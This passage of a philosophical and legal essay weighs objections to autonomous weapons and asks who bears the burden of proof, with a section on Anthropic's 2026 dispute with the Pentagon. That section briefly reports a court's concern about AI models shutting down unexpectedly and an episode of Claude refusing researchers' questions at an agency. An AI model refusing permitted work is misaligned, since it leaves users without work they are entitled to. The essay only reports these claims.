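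This makes the objection clearer but doesn't explain why a dignified death requires a killer who appreciates such things. Haiden considers several explanations and finds that none shows that killing by machine necessarily violates dignity. Heyns feared, for example, that people who can kill at the press of a button will come to think of their enemies as vermin. Haiden calls this speculative and suggests precautions, such as counting the deaths and making leaders justify each launch. Others worry about the dignity of the people who use the weapons, since the machine deprives them of the chance to make moral decisions. But the users still decide whether to launch it, much as generals far from the front decide whether to attack.

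Leveringhaus compares the machine with artillery. A soldier fires a mortar towards enemy positions, and the shell may kill several people or nobody. Often there is no further reason why one man died and not another. If the mortar doesn't violate the dead man's dignity, it's hard to see why a machine that chooses the middle of three tanks would violate its commander's. Birnbacher raises the same difficulty when he asks whether bombing is any less cruel.

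A defender of dignity might say that the man with the mortar knows what death is and risks it himself. Leveringhaus doubts this was true of the NATO pilots over Kosovo, who were in much less danger than the people below. He also points out that this answer makes the permissibility of killing depend on the killer's state of mind. Many philosophers think it depends instead on whether the target is liable to attack.

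He concludes that either every such form of killing threatens dignity, which would support pacifism, or none does. But someone could condemn every weapon that kills without anyone attending to the people in its path, mortars included, and still accept a rifle shot. Heyns's requirement also suggests a difference between the two weapons. An officer who orders mortar fire on a trench has normally made a decision about that trench on that day, while an officer who launches the tank-hunter has made no such decision about any particular tank. This is a difference of degree, though, and like the argument from human agency, it concerns when the decision is made. It would be odd for an absolute prohibition to depend on a difference of a few hours.

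Yet dignity is supposed to provide an absolute prohibition. Haiden shows how strict it can be with a ruling by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. The court held that the armed forces could not shoot down a passenger aircraft captured by terrorists, even to save people on the ground, partly because this would use the passengers as a means of protecting others. On this view, if killing by machine violated the tank crew's dignity, as Leveringhaus accepts, no humanitarian gain could justify it.

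The passengers, however, had done nothing to make themselves liable to attack, while on Walzer's view the crew have no claim against being killed. Leveringhaus adds that combatants have much less protection than civilians against being used as instruments, since their own state already uses them that way. They do keep some protection, since it would be wrong to burn a soldier to death with a flamethrower when a single shot would stop him, and international law bans blinding lasers. But a shell fired by a machine causes no more pain than one fired by a gunner. If the enemy may kill these people anyway, and the only loss lies in who or what chose the target, that loss doesn't seem to call for a prohibition as strict as the one on killing innocent passengers.

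### Killing for the right reasons

Some philosophers find the fault in the killer's mind rather than in how the victim is treated. *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, 2015) defends the common aversion to autonomous weapons with two objections. One, which Skerker and colleagues restate, is that a machine cannot kill for the right reasons.

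The idea goes back at least to Augustine and Aquinas, who cared about a soldier's inner disposition as well as his conduct, and just war theorists still ask whether a state goes to war with the right intention. If a soldier shot an enemy rifleman because the man once cheated him at cards, many people would say that the soldier did something wrong, even though the rifleman was liable to attack. A machine can't have a bad motive or a good one. Acting for a reason seems to require beliefs and desires, and probably consciousness, so if machines have none of these, they kill for no reason.

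Skerker and colleagues point out that this objection could also count in favour of machines. If most soldiers killed out of hatred or some other evil motive, anyone who cared about reasons should be glad to replace them with machines. The objection would then depend on an estimate of soldiers' actual motives. It also leaves out the officer, who may have excellent reasons for launching the weapon.

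In reply, they suggest that what matters is the capacity to act for moral reasons, whether or not a soldier exercises it. A soldier who kills out of hatred has a conscience he could have listened to, which a machine lacks. The objection then no longer depends on guesses about motives, but it has become a different objection. The original complaint was that the killing was done badly, whereas a killing out of pure hatred meets the new requirement. The revised objection is close to Leveringhaus's view that a soldier's ability to act otherwise is valuable.

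Suppose a conscientious soldier fires at a lawful target and a stray round kills a child. In a second attack, a machine fires for no reason and hits only the target. It would be strange to prefer the first attack because the soldier meant well. Good reasons may make a killing better, but there is no evident ground for giving their absence more weight than lives. The most natural inference is that their absence is an ordinary moral loss, which larger gains always outweigh.

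### What combatants grant one another

Skerker and colleagues think they can give the objection a firmer basis. They start from the moral equality of combatants, the doctrine that soldiers on both sides may kill one another whether or not their side's war is just. They explain this equality by the claims people give up to others.

A foreign police officer does not wrong a tourist by ordering her out of a building, provided that the officer serves a just institution and follows its rules. Everyone has a duty to support such institutions, which involves giving up some claims against the people who staff them. In the same way, we can regard volunteer soldiers as giving up their claim not to be attacked by enemy soldiers who fight by the rules. In exchange, they gain permission to attack those enemies. They keep their claim not to be attacked by others, so a civilian who shoots a soldier may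 still wrong him.

But a person can give up such a claim only to someone who can bear duties in return. Skerker and colleagues think that bearing duties requires understanding what a human life is worth, which people come to understand because their own lives and projects matter to them. It also requires seeing that moral rules differ in kind from the rules of a game. A machine can apply the rules of war without any of this. The officer cannot hand over his own permission to the machine either, just as a client who lets her accountant see her financial records hasn't agreed to let him send them to another firm. So an officer who uses an autonomous weapon against enemy soldiers breaks the bargain between combatants and violates the soldiers' rights, even if the weapon kills nobody else.

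This claim is much stronger than any Leveringhaus makes, since it would give the tank crew a complaint whether or not they were asleep. Skerker and colleagues also accept its surprising implication that an army would likewise wrong its enemies by sending trained dogs, children or sadistic sociopaths to kill them, because none of these can bear the relevant duties.

They discuss an objection posed as a dilemma. If a weapon is too simple to follow the moral rules of war, the officer kills with it as he would with any other weapon. If it is sophisticated enough to follow them, it must be a moral agent, so soldiers could give up their claims to it. They grant the point about simple weapons, which probably exempts the tank-hunter. For sophisticated weapons, they distinguish three kinds of mistake. A soldier makes an empirical mistake when he takes a camera for a gun, a practical mistake when he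 reacts too slowly or misses because he is tired, and a moral mistake when he knows all the facts but weighs them wrongly. A machine could follow the rules better than soldiers do by making far fewer empirical and practical mistakes, without understanding morality.

That shows how a machine could be sophisticated without being a moral agent, but not that the officer has stopped being the one who kills. Because enemy soldiers have given the officer permission to attack them, Skerker and colleagues need the second claim too. They assert that the machine's "intermediate status" prevents the officer from counting as the person who targets the enemy, but this is very similar to the middle position they found questionable when Sparrow relied on it.

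The reason soldiers supposedly accept the rules of war raises another problem. Those rules let each army do its job while limiting the suffering on both sides. If autonomous weapons reduced suffering further, soldiers would seem to have good reason to let enemy officers use them, as they already do with torpedoes. The soldiers would be granting permission to the officers, which is possible even if Skerker and colleagues are right that nobody can grant it to a machine.

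They offer the account to explain why many people find killing by robot grotesque, and they don't expect it to convince those who reject the moral equality of combatants. One of the three admits to finding death by robot no worse than death at the hands of a terrorist. They take no position on whether gains could outweigh the violation, and say they are not trying to rule out autonomous weapons in every case. If killing by robot violates a right, the natural inference is that the right has a threshold, since many philosophers think rights can be overridden when enough is at stake. That threshold might be fairly low, because the right concerns who may kill the soldier, not whether anyone may.

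Civilians present a different difficulty. Normally, one person violates another's right by breaching a duty to her. If a machine has no duties and kills a villager by mistake, it has violated her rights no more than a falling rock would. Yet her death was hardly bad luck, since people sent the machine. If they were careless, they breached their own duty to her. If they took every reasonable precaution, it is less clear that anyone breached a duty to her. Programming the machine to behave as though it had duties might protect villagers very well, but if it still killed one by mistake, the programming wouldn't mean that anyone had breached a duty to her.

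A machine's designers have reason to give it stricter rules than the ones soldiers follow. A terrified conscript who shoots the wrong person may have an excuse, and people can forgive him, but a machine can't be terrified or forgiven.

### When nobody is responsible

The worry about who answers for the villager's death is the best-known objection to autonomous weapons. Sparrow made it in his 2007 article "Killer Robots". In Skerker and colleagues' version, the argument starts from the premise that it is wrong to wage war unless one can justly hold someone responsible for the deaths of the enemy combatants one kills. No programmer or commanding officer can justly be held responsible for what a highly sophisticated machine does, nor can the machine itself, and there are no other plausible candidates. Waging war with such machines is therefore wrong.

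The best of Leveringhaus's four replies is that the argument is too quick to excuse the people who deploy the weapon. They know that it may behave in ways they can't foresee, and they launch it anyway. Not knowing exactly what it will do doesn't excuse them, just as someone who releases a tiger in a market isn't excused by not knowing whom it would bite.

He also questions the first premise. If a killing is permissible because the target is liable to attack, a killer who cannot be held responsible may still kill permissibly. This argument persuades only people who already reject the older view that the killer's intentions are decisive, but it shows that the premise needs a defence.

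His other replies are weaker. He observes that responsibility can look forward as well as back, so an army could make someone responsible for supervising the weapon. As he acknowledges, this fits a weapon with a person on the loop better than one with everyone out of the loop. He also notes that states can pay for the damage. The United States compensated Afghan families after Staff Sergeant Robert Bales went on a shooting rampage, although he had acted outside the chain of command. But compensation is different from blame, and in that case there was also a sergeant to put on trial. Sparrow fears that with autonomous weapons there will be no such person.

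Jenkins and Purves object that if a machine never made mistakes, it would be mysterious why anyone should care who would be to blame for one. This would matter if Sparrow were worried only about war crimes, but his first premise covers the deaths of all enemy combatants, including those killed lawfully. He thinks killing people without anyone being answerable for it treats them as vermin, so his early argument already contained the concern with respect that he developed later.

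Sparrow makes responsibility a condition of waging war at all, so on his view no humanitarian gain could compensate for its absence. A less demanding view is that it is merely good to have someone who answers for a killing. On that view, humanitarian gains can outweigh the loss of responsibility, and the loss can't be very serious. Suppose that soldiers would unlawfully kill ten villagers and a court would convict every soldier involved, while machines would kill two villagers and leave nobody to convict. Choosing the soldiers for the sake of the trials would mean caring more about punishing wrongs than about preventing them.

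### Killing as a routine

All these accounts would apply to a single killing by a single machine. In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz (2023) are more concerned with the effects of armies organising killing as a system. They argue that some of the worst killing in history was calm and orderly, and that it damaged both the people it targeted and the people who took part. They are responding to defenders of autonomous weapons, who often say that machines will be free of rage and fear.

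Putting targets into fixed categories damages them by hiding the differences between them. In Vietnam, American commanders under Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, measured progress by the number of enemy dead. Soldiers came to regard anyone in a conical hat or loose black clothing as a possible enemy, and one medic later described the policy as "a real incentivizing of death". Renic and Schwarz see a similar process in image-recognition software, which learns from labelled pictures and then estimates the probability that a new object belongs to the category "enemy". That estimate may have little to do with what the person has done or intends.

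To explain the damage to the killers, they draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who identified three processes by which people lose their inhibitions against mass violence. Authorisation allows people to leave the moral decision to someone above them. Routinisation breaks the work into small technical tasks, so people seldom have occasion for moral doubt. Dehumanisation makes the victims seem to fall outside morality. With autonomous weapons, the authority can be the machine. Operators tend to defer to the software when they have only seconds to react and don't understand how it reached its result. Barack Obama said of the American drone programme that it began to create "the illusion that it is not war".

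Renic and Schwarz also respond to the objection that a robot's missile burns and tears bodies just as a drone's does. They argue that the indignity lies in selecting the target, which a machine does without any conception of the person as a person.

Renic and Schwarz draw their historical evidence from killing by people, which limits what it can show about autonomous weapons. McNamara's army produced its body counts with human soldiers, and the drone programme had human pilots. Renic and Schwarz accept that the danger lies in systems generally, and they explicitly decline to equate autonomous weapons with genocide. They also mention in a note that many accounts of drone warfare describe intimacy and psychological strain, and that the dehumanisation they report occurred mainly among policymakers. As they also acknowledge, the laws of war are themselves a system of fixed categories, and they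 protect prisoners and civilians because individual judgement is unreliable.

They reply that autonomous weapons intensify the process, because the weapons leave people less time and fewer chances to object and make them more likely to trust the machine. This is a plausible prediction, but it may not hold. A cautious army might use the weapons rarely and review each launch, while a careless army with ordinary rifles might repeat what happened in Vietnam.

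Renic and Schwarz don't say whether humanitarian gains could outweigh these harms, because they doubt that the gains will appear at all. Any deaths caused by the erosion of restraint should be counted when calculating the gain. The calculation can also go wrong, as Vietnam illustrates. An army whose software decides who counts as an enemy may report very few civilian deaths because it has classified the dead civilians as enemies. In this part of their argument, the loss is a harm that can be weighed against the benefits like any other, though it is easy to overlook. But they also write that people "deserve to remain free of predation" by systems that cannot weigh their moral worth. That is a claim about dignity, and if it is correct, even a large and well-documented gain would not justify using such systems.

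### Which losses the gains can outweigh

The absolute answers, which reject a weapon even if it would save a great many lives, rest on the most disputed premises. Anyone who gives such an answer has to defend at least one of the claims that the robot does the killing, that a convention has the force of a strict prohibition, that killing by the machine violates dignity but killing by mortar does not, or that a lawful killing is wrong when nobody can be held responsible for it. In the table, "always" means whenever the gains are larger than the loss, and "inferred" means that the answer follows from the structure of the argument but is not stated in the source.

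| What is lost | Can humanitarian gains outweigh it? | Whose answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency at the moment of attack | Only above a threshold | Author's own |
| A relation of respect, if the robot does the killing | Never | Inferred |
| Respect as a matter of convention | Never, while the convention lasts | Inferred |
| The target's dignity | Never | Inferred for Heyns; critics of the argument read it this way |
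| Killing for the right reasons | Always | Inferred |
| The bargain between combatants | Only above a threshold | Inferred; the authors leave it open |
| Responsibility, as a condition of waging war | Never | Inferred |
| Responsibility, as one good among others | Always | Inferred |
| Restraint among those who kill | Always | Inferred |
| Freedom from systems that cannot weigh a person's worth | Never | Inferred |

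## Who has to prove the case

Humanitarian gains can outweigh the loss of human agency only if the gains are real, and so far neither side can be certain whether they are. In the meantime, what armies should do depends on which side has the burden of proof. If nobody can show whether the tank-hunter kills fewer civilians than a drone pilot would, the army may launch it if the burden is on the weapon's opponents, but not if it is on the weapon's defenders.

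Some philosophers dislike burdens of proof in philosophy, since a theory doesn't become true because its critics ran out of arguments. In *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate*, Zając (2024) argues that the debate over autonomous weapons needs one anyway, because it concerns law and safety, and because states will either field the weapons or not, whatever philosophers conclude. He adds that the debate is deadlocked and that no major participant has changed their mind about the basic issue.

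### Four ways to assign the burden

Leveringhaus places the burden of proof on the weapons' defenders. The best reason for doing so is that using the weapons means accepting a certain loss in exchange for a predicted gain. An army that sends tank-hunters instead of gunners gives up, on every mission, the chance that somebody will spare a sleeping crew, even if the weapon works perfectly. The gain is the lives the weapons are predicted to save, but even Heller, in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, agrees with his critics that the optimistic predictions almost always come from companies with a financial interest in the technology.

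If the weapon is as good as its makers claim, people will die during the wait for proof whom it would have saved. Because the loss from using it is certain and the gain is not, there is reason to count the loss in full and discount the gain, but not to treat the gain as zero until someone proves it.

Heller, one of the best-known advocates of autonomous weapons, also writes that the burden "will always be on the state that wants to use an autonomous weapon". The state has to show that the weapon can comply with humanitarian law at least as well as human soldiers in the particular combat situation. Heller thinks machines may manage this fairly soon in the air and at sea, but in close fighting in crowded cities it may take decades or never happen. He accepts the burden because his whole case rests on results. If machines can't make war less cruel, he writes, he will happily join the Campaign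 to Stop Killer Robots.

In his 2022 chapter, Leveringhaus allows that a high enough gain could justify autonomous weapons. This doesn't fit Heller's description of him as a scholar who would reject them even if they caused fewer civilian casualties. The two agree about who must prove the case but differ about how much there is to prove. Heller gives no weight to the loss of human agency, so he would accept a machine that merely equals soldiers.

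Even equality may be hard to show. The legal scholar Marta Bo, one of the critics Heller is answering, points out that nobody can compare a machine's targeting errors with human ones without statistics on the human errors. She also doubts that tests prove much, because an accuracy rate from one sample of data may not hold in new circumstances, which are common in war. Heller replies that psychologists can estimate how often soldiers will make mistakes, and that good statistics exist on how accurately soldiers shoot. He thinks the problem with tests is worse in training soldiers. A machine can be run through far more situations because it doesn't eat or sleep, and no exercise can give a soldier a realistic fear of death.

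These are decent replies to someone who claims that machines could never win the comparison. But Heller also complains that his critics offer no evidence that the problems with human soldiers are less serious, when his own rule requires the state, not his critics, to supply the comparison. If nobody knows how often soldiers mistake a farmer for a fighter, the state can't show that its machine makes that mistake no more often, so it hasn't proved its case.

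Zając argues that defenders of autonomous weapons must show that the weapons can comply with the laws of war, while opponents must justify every other objection. The defenders' burden is heavy for an actual weapon, because Zając would let an army deploy it only if it passes tests that realistically reproduce the surroundings and the way the army means to use it. He suspects that many designs will fail, especially those that rely on machine learning, and that all of them may fail for a while.

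Defenders of autonomous weapons have little to prove when the argument is about whether any such weapon could ever be lawful, because a single example is enough. Zając's example is an uncrewed fighter that attacks enemy aircraft only inside a zone closed to civilian traffic. Every aircraft in the zone is military, and a crew fighting at long range has no way to surrender except by bailing out. So there are no civilians or surrendering soldiers that the fighter could mistake for targets.

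Zając's case for why opponents carry the rest of the burden starts from the laws of war. These laws are already a compromise between military need and humanity, so an army can't cite military need again to excuse breaking them. Objections based on dignity or mercy contain no such compromise, so military need still has to be weighed against them. Governments have a duty to defend their citizens, whose human rights depend on a state that can protect them. Asking Ukraine, Taiwan or South Korea to give up a powerful weapon means asking their people to accept a serious risk, and whoever asks owes them a reason. Zając wants that reason to rest on values as widely shared as national defence, and wants critics to apply it to other weapons too.

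He finds that the objections mostly fall short. The strongest is that autonomous weapons might attack nuclear forces, but only some types could do that, so it doesn't obviously support banning all of them. Terrorists and dictators already ignore the law, and he doubts another treaty would stop them.

However, Zając's argument assumes that autonomous weapons would bring at least as large a military advantage as drones did. He assumes this partly because the debate would hardly matter otherwise, but he also calls the weapons' military value "somewhat speculative". The assumption is generous in an article about the burden of proof. A government that cites its duty of defence to answer the objections should have to show that it needs autonomous weapons rather than piloted ones. That duty also cannot justify the weapons for an army that is planning to invade its neighbour, and Zając himself values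 military strength only in governments that respect human rights.

Leveringhaus's objection partly passes Zając's test. Leveringhaus applies the objection to other weapons too, and accepts that some long-established ones are harder to justify under it than people had supposed. But mercy towards a lawful target may not be as widely shared a value as national defence.

The duty to protect one's own soldiers seems to put the burden of proof on those who would forbid autonomous weapons. In a 2010 paper about drones, Bradley Strawser argued that a state must not expose its soldiers to unnecessary lethal risk. If an army fighting for a just cause can do a job equally well with a remotely piloted drone as with a crewed aircraft, it is obliged to use the drone. On this view, anyone who wants to withhold safer equipment must justify doing so. But Strawser held that the objections to autonomous weapons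 were strong enough to override the duty.

In *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, written for the Blog of the APA in 2022, the philosopher Erich Riesen argues that Strawser's principle should also cover psychological and moral risk. A drone pilot in Nevada is already about as safe from the enemy as anyone can be, but may still suffer depression, post-traumatic stress or guilt. Moral risk is the risk of becoming blameworthy. When a drone kills a civilian unjustly, much of the blame may fall on one young pilot, whereas an autonomous weapon would spread it over designers, testers, commanders and regulators. Riesen thinks this is better even if the total blame stays the same, just as it is better for a hundred people to feel one unit of pain each than for one person to feel a hundred.

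An autonomous weapon would then only have to match the average performance of piloted drones under the laws of war, because the benefit to the pilots would be reason enough to use it. Riesen adds that an army loses no life when a robot is destroyed, so it can demand more certainty about targets or try non-lethal force first. He concludes that anyone who wants a ban has a "high moral hill" to climb.

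The comparison with pain is weak. Guilt over a dead villager is unpleasant, but it is also a fitting response to her death and makes people more careful. Riesen replies that spreading the blame might make a drone pilot careless but can't change how a machine behaves. But spreading the blame can change how carefully people test the machine and how readily they launch it.

His principle also leaves the defenders of autonomous weapons with more to prove than it first appears. The duty to use such a weapon arises only if it complies with the law as well as drones do, so the defenders must show that it does before opponents have anything to rebut.

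### How confident an army must be

An invented example makes the standard of proof easier to think about. Suppose an army is considering tank-hunters in place of piloted drones for one campaign. If the weapon performs as its makers claim, it will save G lives compared with the drones. If it doesn't, H more people will die than with the drones. The army's confidence that the weapon performs as claimed is p, between 0 and 1. In either case, nobody can decide to spare a crew after launch. L is the weight of losing that ability, measured in lives so that it can be combined with G and H.

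The expected benefit is pG − (1 − p)H − L. Using the weapon is justified only if this is above zero, which means that

p > (H + L) / (G + H).

Suppose G = 10 and H = 20. If the loss of human agency weighs nothing, as Heller believes, the army must be more than 67 per cent confident. This is stricter than "more likely than not" because failure would cause twice as many deaths as success would prevent. If the loss weighs as much as four lives, the required confidence rises to 80 per cent. If it weighs as much as ten, the army would have to be more than 100 per cent confident, which is impossible. Even perfect evidence wouldn't be enough, since the ten lives saved would only offset the loss of human agency.

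Even when the loss Leveringhaus describes is far too small to rule the weapon out, it makes the standard of proof stricter. A larger gain would relax the standard again, so it is hard to judge his demand for a high gain separately from his silence about the evidence.

Strawser's duty counts on the other side of the sum. If the tank-hunters replaced an infantry attack that would have killed four of the army's own soldiers, they would spare those four however well they recognised tanks. The four lives saved would offset a loss of agency worth four lives, and the bar would fall back from 80 to 67 per cent. This treats a soldier's life as equal to a villager's, and many people would say that soldiers should accept some danger to protect villagers. If the tank-hunters replaced drones, there would be no soldiers' lives to count, and Riesen would have to persuade the army that a pilot's distress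 and guilt should count.

The formula is crude. A weapon can work well in a desert and badly in a village, so the army needs a separate p for each kind of place, as Heller's situation-by-situation test implies. The formula also allows for only two outcomes, but there are more. Someone who thinks that killing by machine violates an absolute right will refuse to assign L a number.

The formula doesn't remove the need for a burden of proof either. If G were 40, H were 10 and L were 4, the bar would be only 28 per cent. An army with no test results might argue that the weapon was as likely as not to work, and launch it. If the burden is on the defenders, the army needs evidence for its confidence and can't treat ignorance as a 50 per cent chance. That seems right when a government is judging a weapon it wants, because it can easily talk itself into a favourable guess.

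### Developing, using and banning

Much of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions. Heller and Riesen, for example, could both be right. Heller is talking about a state that wants to use a weapon in a given situation. Riesen argues that states should keep developing the weapons and shouldn't ban them now, but he says explicitly that he isn't arguing for their use, all things considered.

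If the army in the earlier campaign, where G is 10, H is 20 and L is 4, is only 30 per cent confident that the weapon performs as claimed, launching it has an expected loss of fifteen lives. But engineers might be able to test the weapon on a range first, without endangering anyone. There would then be a 30 per cent chance of getting a weapon whose benefit, after subtracting the loss of agency, is worth six lives, and a 70 per cent chance that the engineers would scrap it. The expected benefit is 1.8 lives, less the cost of the tests. Someone with this evidence should therefore oppose using the weapon but support developing it.

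This assumes that the army would scrap a weapon that failed its tests. It may not after spending billions, and a rival may copy the design and skip the tests. Zając himself warns that if designs keep failing, industry and the armed forces may press for easier tests. People who oppose development often do so for these reasons, so they need to provide evidence about how governments behave, more than about how well machines recognise tanks.

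A ban covers every army and every situation, perhaps for decades. Zając's fighter is a good counterexample to the claim that no autonomous weapon could ever obey the law, but one harmless example doesn't defeat every argument for a ban. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines forbids even mines that deactivate themselves after a set time, and one reason to write a rule so broadly is that a narrower one is hard to enforce. A supporter of a ban on autonomous weapons could concede that the fighter is lawful and still argue that armies would not limit themselves to such cases.

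Leveringhaus and Zając disagree even when these questions are separated. If an army wanted to use a tank-hunting weapon that had passed every legal test, Leveringhaus would still ask the weapon's defenders to show high humanitarian gains. Zając would instead ask its opponents to explain why the army shouldn't use it.

Neither seems quite right. Leveringhaus has already given the opponents a reason, so it is fair to expect an answer, but that answer only has to outweigh the loss of an optional mercy. It's also unclear why the answer has to be humanitarian. If the tank-hunters stopped an invasion, the people they defended would have gained something very important, even if just as many people died in each battle.

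### What the law requires

Existing law requires less than Leveringhaus does. It requires states to check that a weapon is lawful, but not to show that an autonomous weapon would save lives.

The main check is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether its use "would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by international law (quoted in Heller). The burden therefore falls on the state that wants the weapon, beginning during development. Heller insists that the state can't leave this determination to the manufacturer.

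But the state also decides whether its own weapon is lawful. Article 36 doesn't provide for an outside examiner, set a standard of evidence or require anyone to publish the result. The United States has never ratified the protocol, although it reviews new weapons under its own policy.

Article 36 also differs from Heller's test because it involves no comparison with soldiers. A weapon might pass even if it obeyed the law somewhat less reliably than infantry. It could also fail despite killing fewer civilians than infantry, if nobody could direct it at a specific target. Another rule does involve comparison. As A News notes, armies must take feasible precautions to protect civilians, including choosing means of attack that limit civilian harm. If a piloted drone is ready and would endanger fewer villagers than the tank-hunter, the officer should normally send the drone. If the tank-hunter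 would endanger fewer, the officer should normally send that instead. If they are equally safe, the officer may choose either.

If attackers doubt whether someone is a civilian, Article 50 of the protocol requires them to treat that person as one. The burden is on the attacker each time, so a farmer carrying a spade that could be mistaken for a rifle doesn't have to prove what it is.

The article doesn't specify how much doubt is enough, so a programmer has to choose a number where a soldier can use judgment. If a weapon fires whenever its software is at least 95 per cent confident that a person is a combatant, somebody has decided that a one-in-twenty chance of killing a civilian doesn't count as doubt. That figure holds only if the software's confidence is accurate. The rule doesn't protect the sleeping tank crew, since nobody doubts what they are, and it doesn't settle whether an army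 may use autonomous weapons at all. But it does show that, under the law, holding fire is preferable to guessing when a mistake would kill someone with a right not to be attacked. This fits a strict standard of proof for weapons aimed at people.

In the United States, the main rules are in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, last updated in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. A person can meet this requirement without approving each attack, by considering the surroundings, deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and determining that its use will be careful and lawful. An officer could therefore launch a tank-hunting weapon at noon without knowing anything about the crew who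 will be asleep when it finds them at three.

Under the directive, senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. The branch of the forces that wants the weapon therefore bears the burden, but it has to persuade only its own department and doesn't have to show that the weapon is better than soldiers. The department can also rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress. It must notify the defence committees within 30 days and explain the change, and until the end of 2029 it must report to them each year on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. As of April 2026, the Congressional Research Service still described writing the directive's requirements into law as an option for Congress.

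### The Red Cross and the Geneva conference

In May 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called on states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are designed or used to attack people, as well as those whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict. If states adopted the ban on attacking people, such a weapon would be illegal whatever its test results and however many lives it saved. For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC proposed requiring human supervision and restricting the kinds of target, the area and duration of an attack, and use where civilians are present.

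Those restrictions might still allow a weapon that hunts tanks, because its target is a vehicle rather than a person. That exception makes sense if the worry is that a machine will misidentify its target. It fits Leveringhaus's worry less well, because the weapon would still kill the crew and nobody could have spared them.

The ICRC repeated its demands in November 2026, when the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons held their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva. A News reported in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) that the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. A month earlier, 163 states had called for negotiations through a committee of the United Nations General Assembly. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting them at the conference. According to Khaama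 Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, about 100 countries supported binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel were among those that opposed the plan.

The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" and insisted that a binding treaty was still possible. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the decision a "watered-down mandate", according to an Associated Press report on WFTV's website.

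The procedure explains much of this outcome. The convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Whoever wants a new rule has to persuade every state, including the ones that build the weapons, while a state that opposes the rule doesn't have to offer any argument or show that the weapons bring any humanitarian gain. In practice, this is close to the reverse of what Leveringhaus recommends. It is also harsher on the weapons' opponents than Zając is, since he would let a good enough argument win.

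### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the San Francisco company Anthropic tried to ask for proof through its contract. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its large language model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. According to the undisputed facts in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon told the company in autumn 2025 to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the ones on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

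Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the refusal in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's leading AI systems were not reliable enough to power them and the necessary guardrails did not exist. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

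In the formula's terms, Amodei's main complaint was that p is too low. He mentioned the judgement that trained troops exercise, but he didn't argue that something would be missing even with a perfectly reliable machine. That puts him nearer to Heller than to Leveringhaus. He wanted someone to show that the weapon is good enough before anyone uses it, and he asked for no humanitarian gain beyond that.

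The Pentagon wanted legality to be the only test, and it intended to judge legality itself. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Todd Blanche, a senior Justice Department official, wrote that military authority and operational control belong to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". Amodei accepted that private companies don't make military decisions. The dispute was over whether a supplier may withhold its product until it is satisfied. The dispute was also largely about future uses, since in April 2026 the Congressional Research Service knew of no public evidence that the Pentagon had put Claude or any comparable model into an autonomous weapon.

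When Anthropic held out, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated it a risk to the military supply chain under two laws, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic sued in two courts.

On 27 August 2026 the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, including that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. On the retaliation claim, Anthropic had to make an initial case, and the burden of proof then shifted to the government to rebut it. The judge found that the government had failed to do so. She also noted that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

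On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail. In *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the law firm Steptoe explains that the judges asked only whether Hegseth's finding was reasonable. They read ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake.

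The government's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The district judge had considered what seems to be the same episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. She found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and she saw no sign that it was unhappy with Anthropic's fix. The standard of proof can't by itself explain the opposite results, because the appeals court was applying a different law, which in the majority's view didn't require a hostile motive. But it is much easier to show that a fear is reasonable than that it is correct.

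Neither court had to decide whether an autonomous weapon running Claude would be safe or would save lives. The case isn't over. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case.

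By then the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, a spokesperson told the news site MeriTalk (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). Hegseth had told the company in February that its concerns were "understandable", but that he had many other suppliers who had never raised them.

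## How large the humanitarian gain must be

Amodei wanted AI systems to be reliable before anyone let them control weapons, but he didn't say how reliable. Years earlier, Ronald Arkin, the roboticist who developed the ethical governor, had proposed that a machine only has to obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, because civilians would then be safer than they are now. He doesn't expect a machine ever to behave perfectly in battle.

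### Better than a frightened soldier

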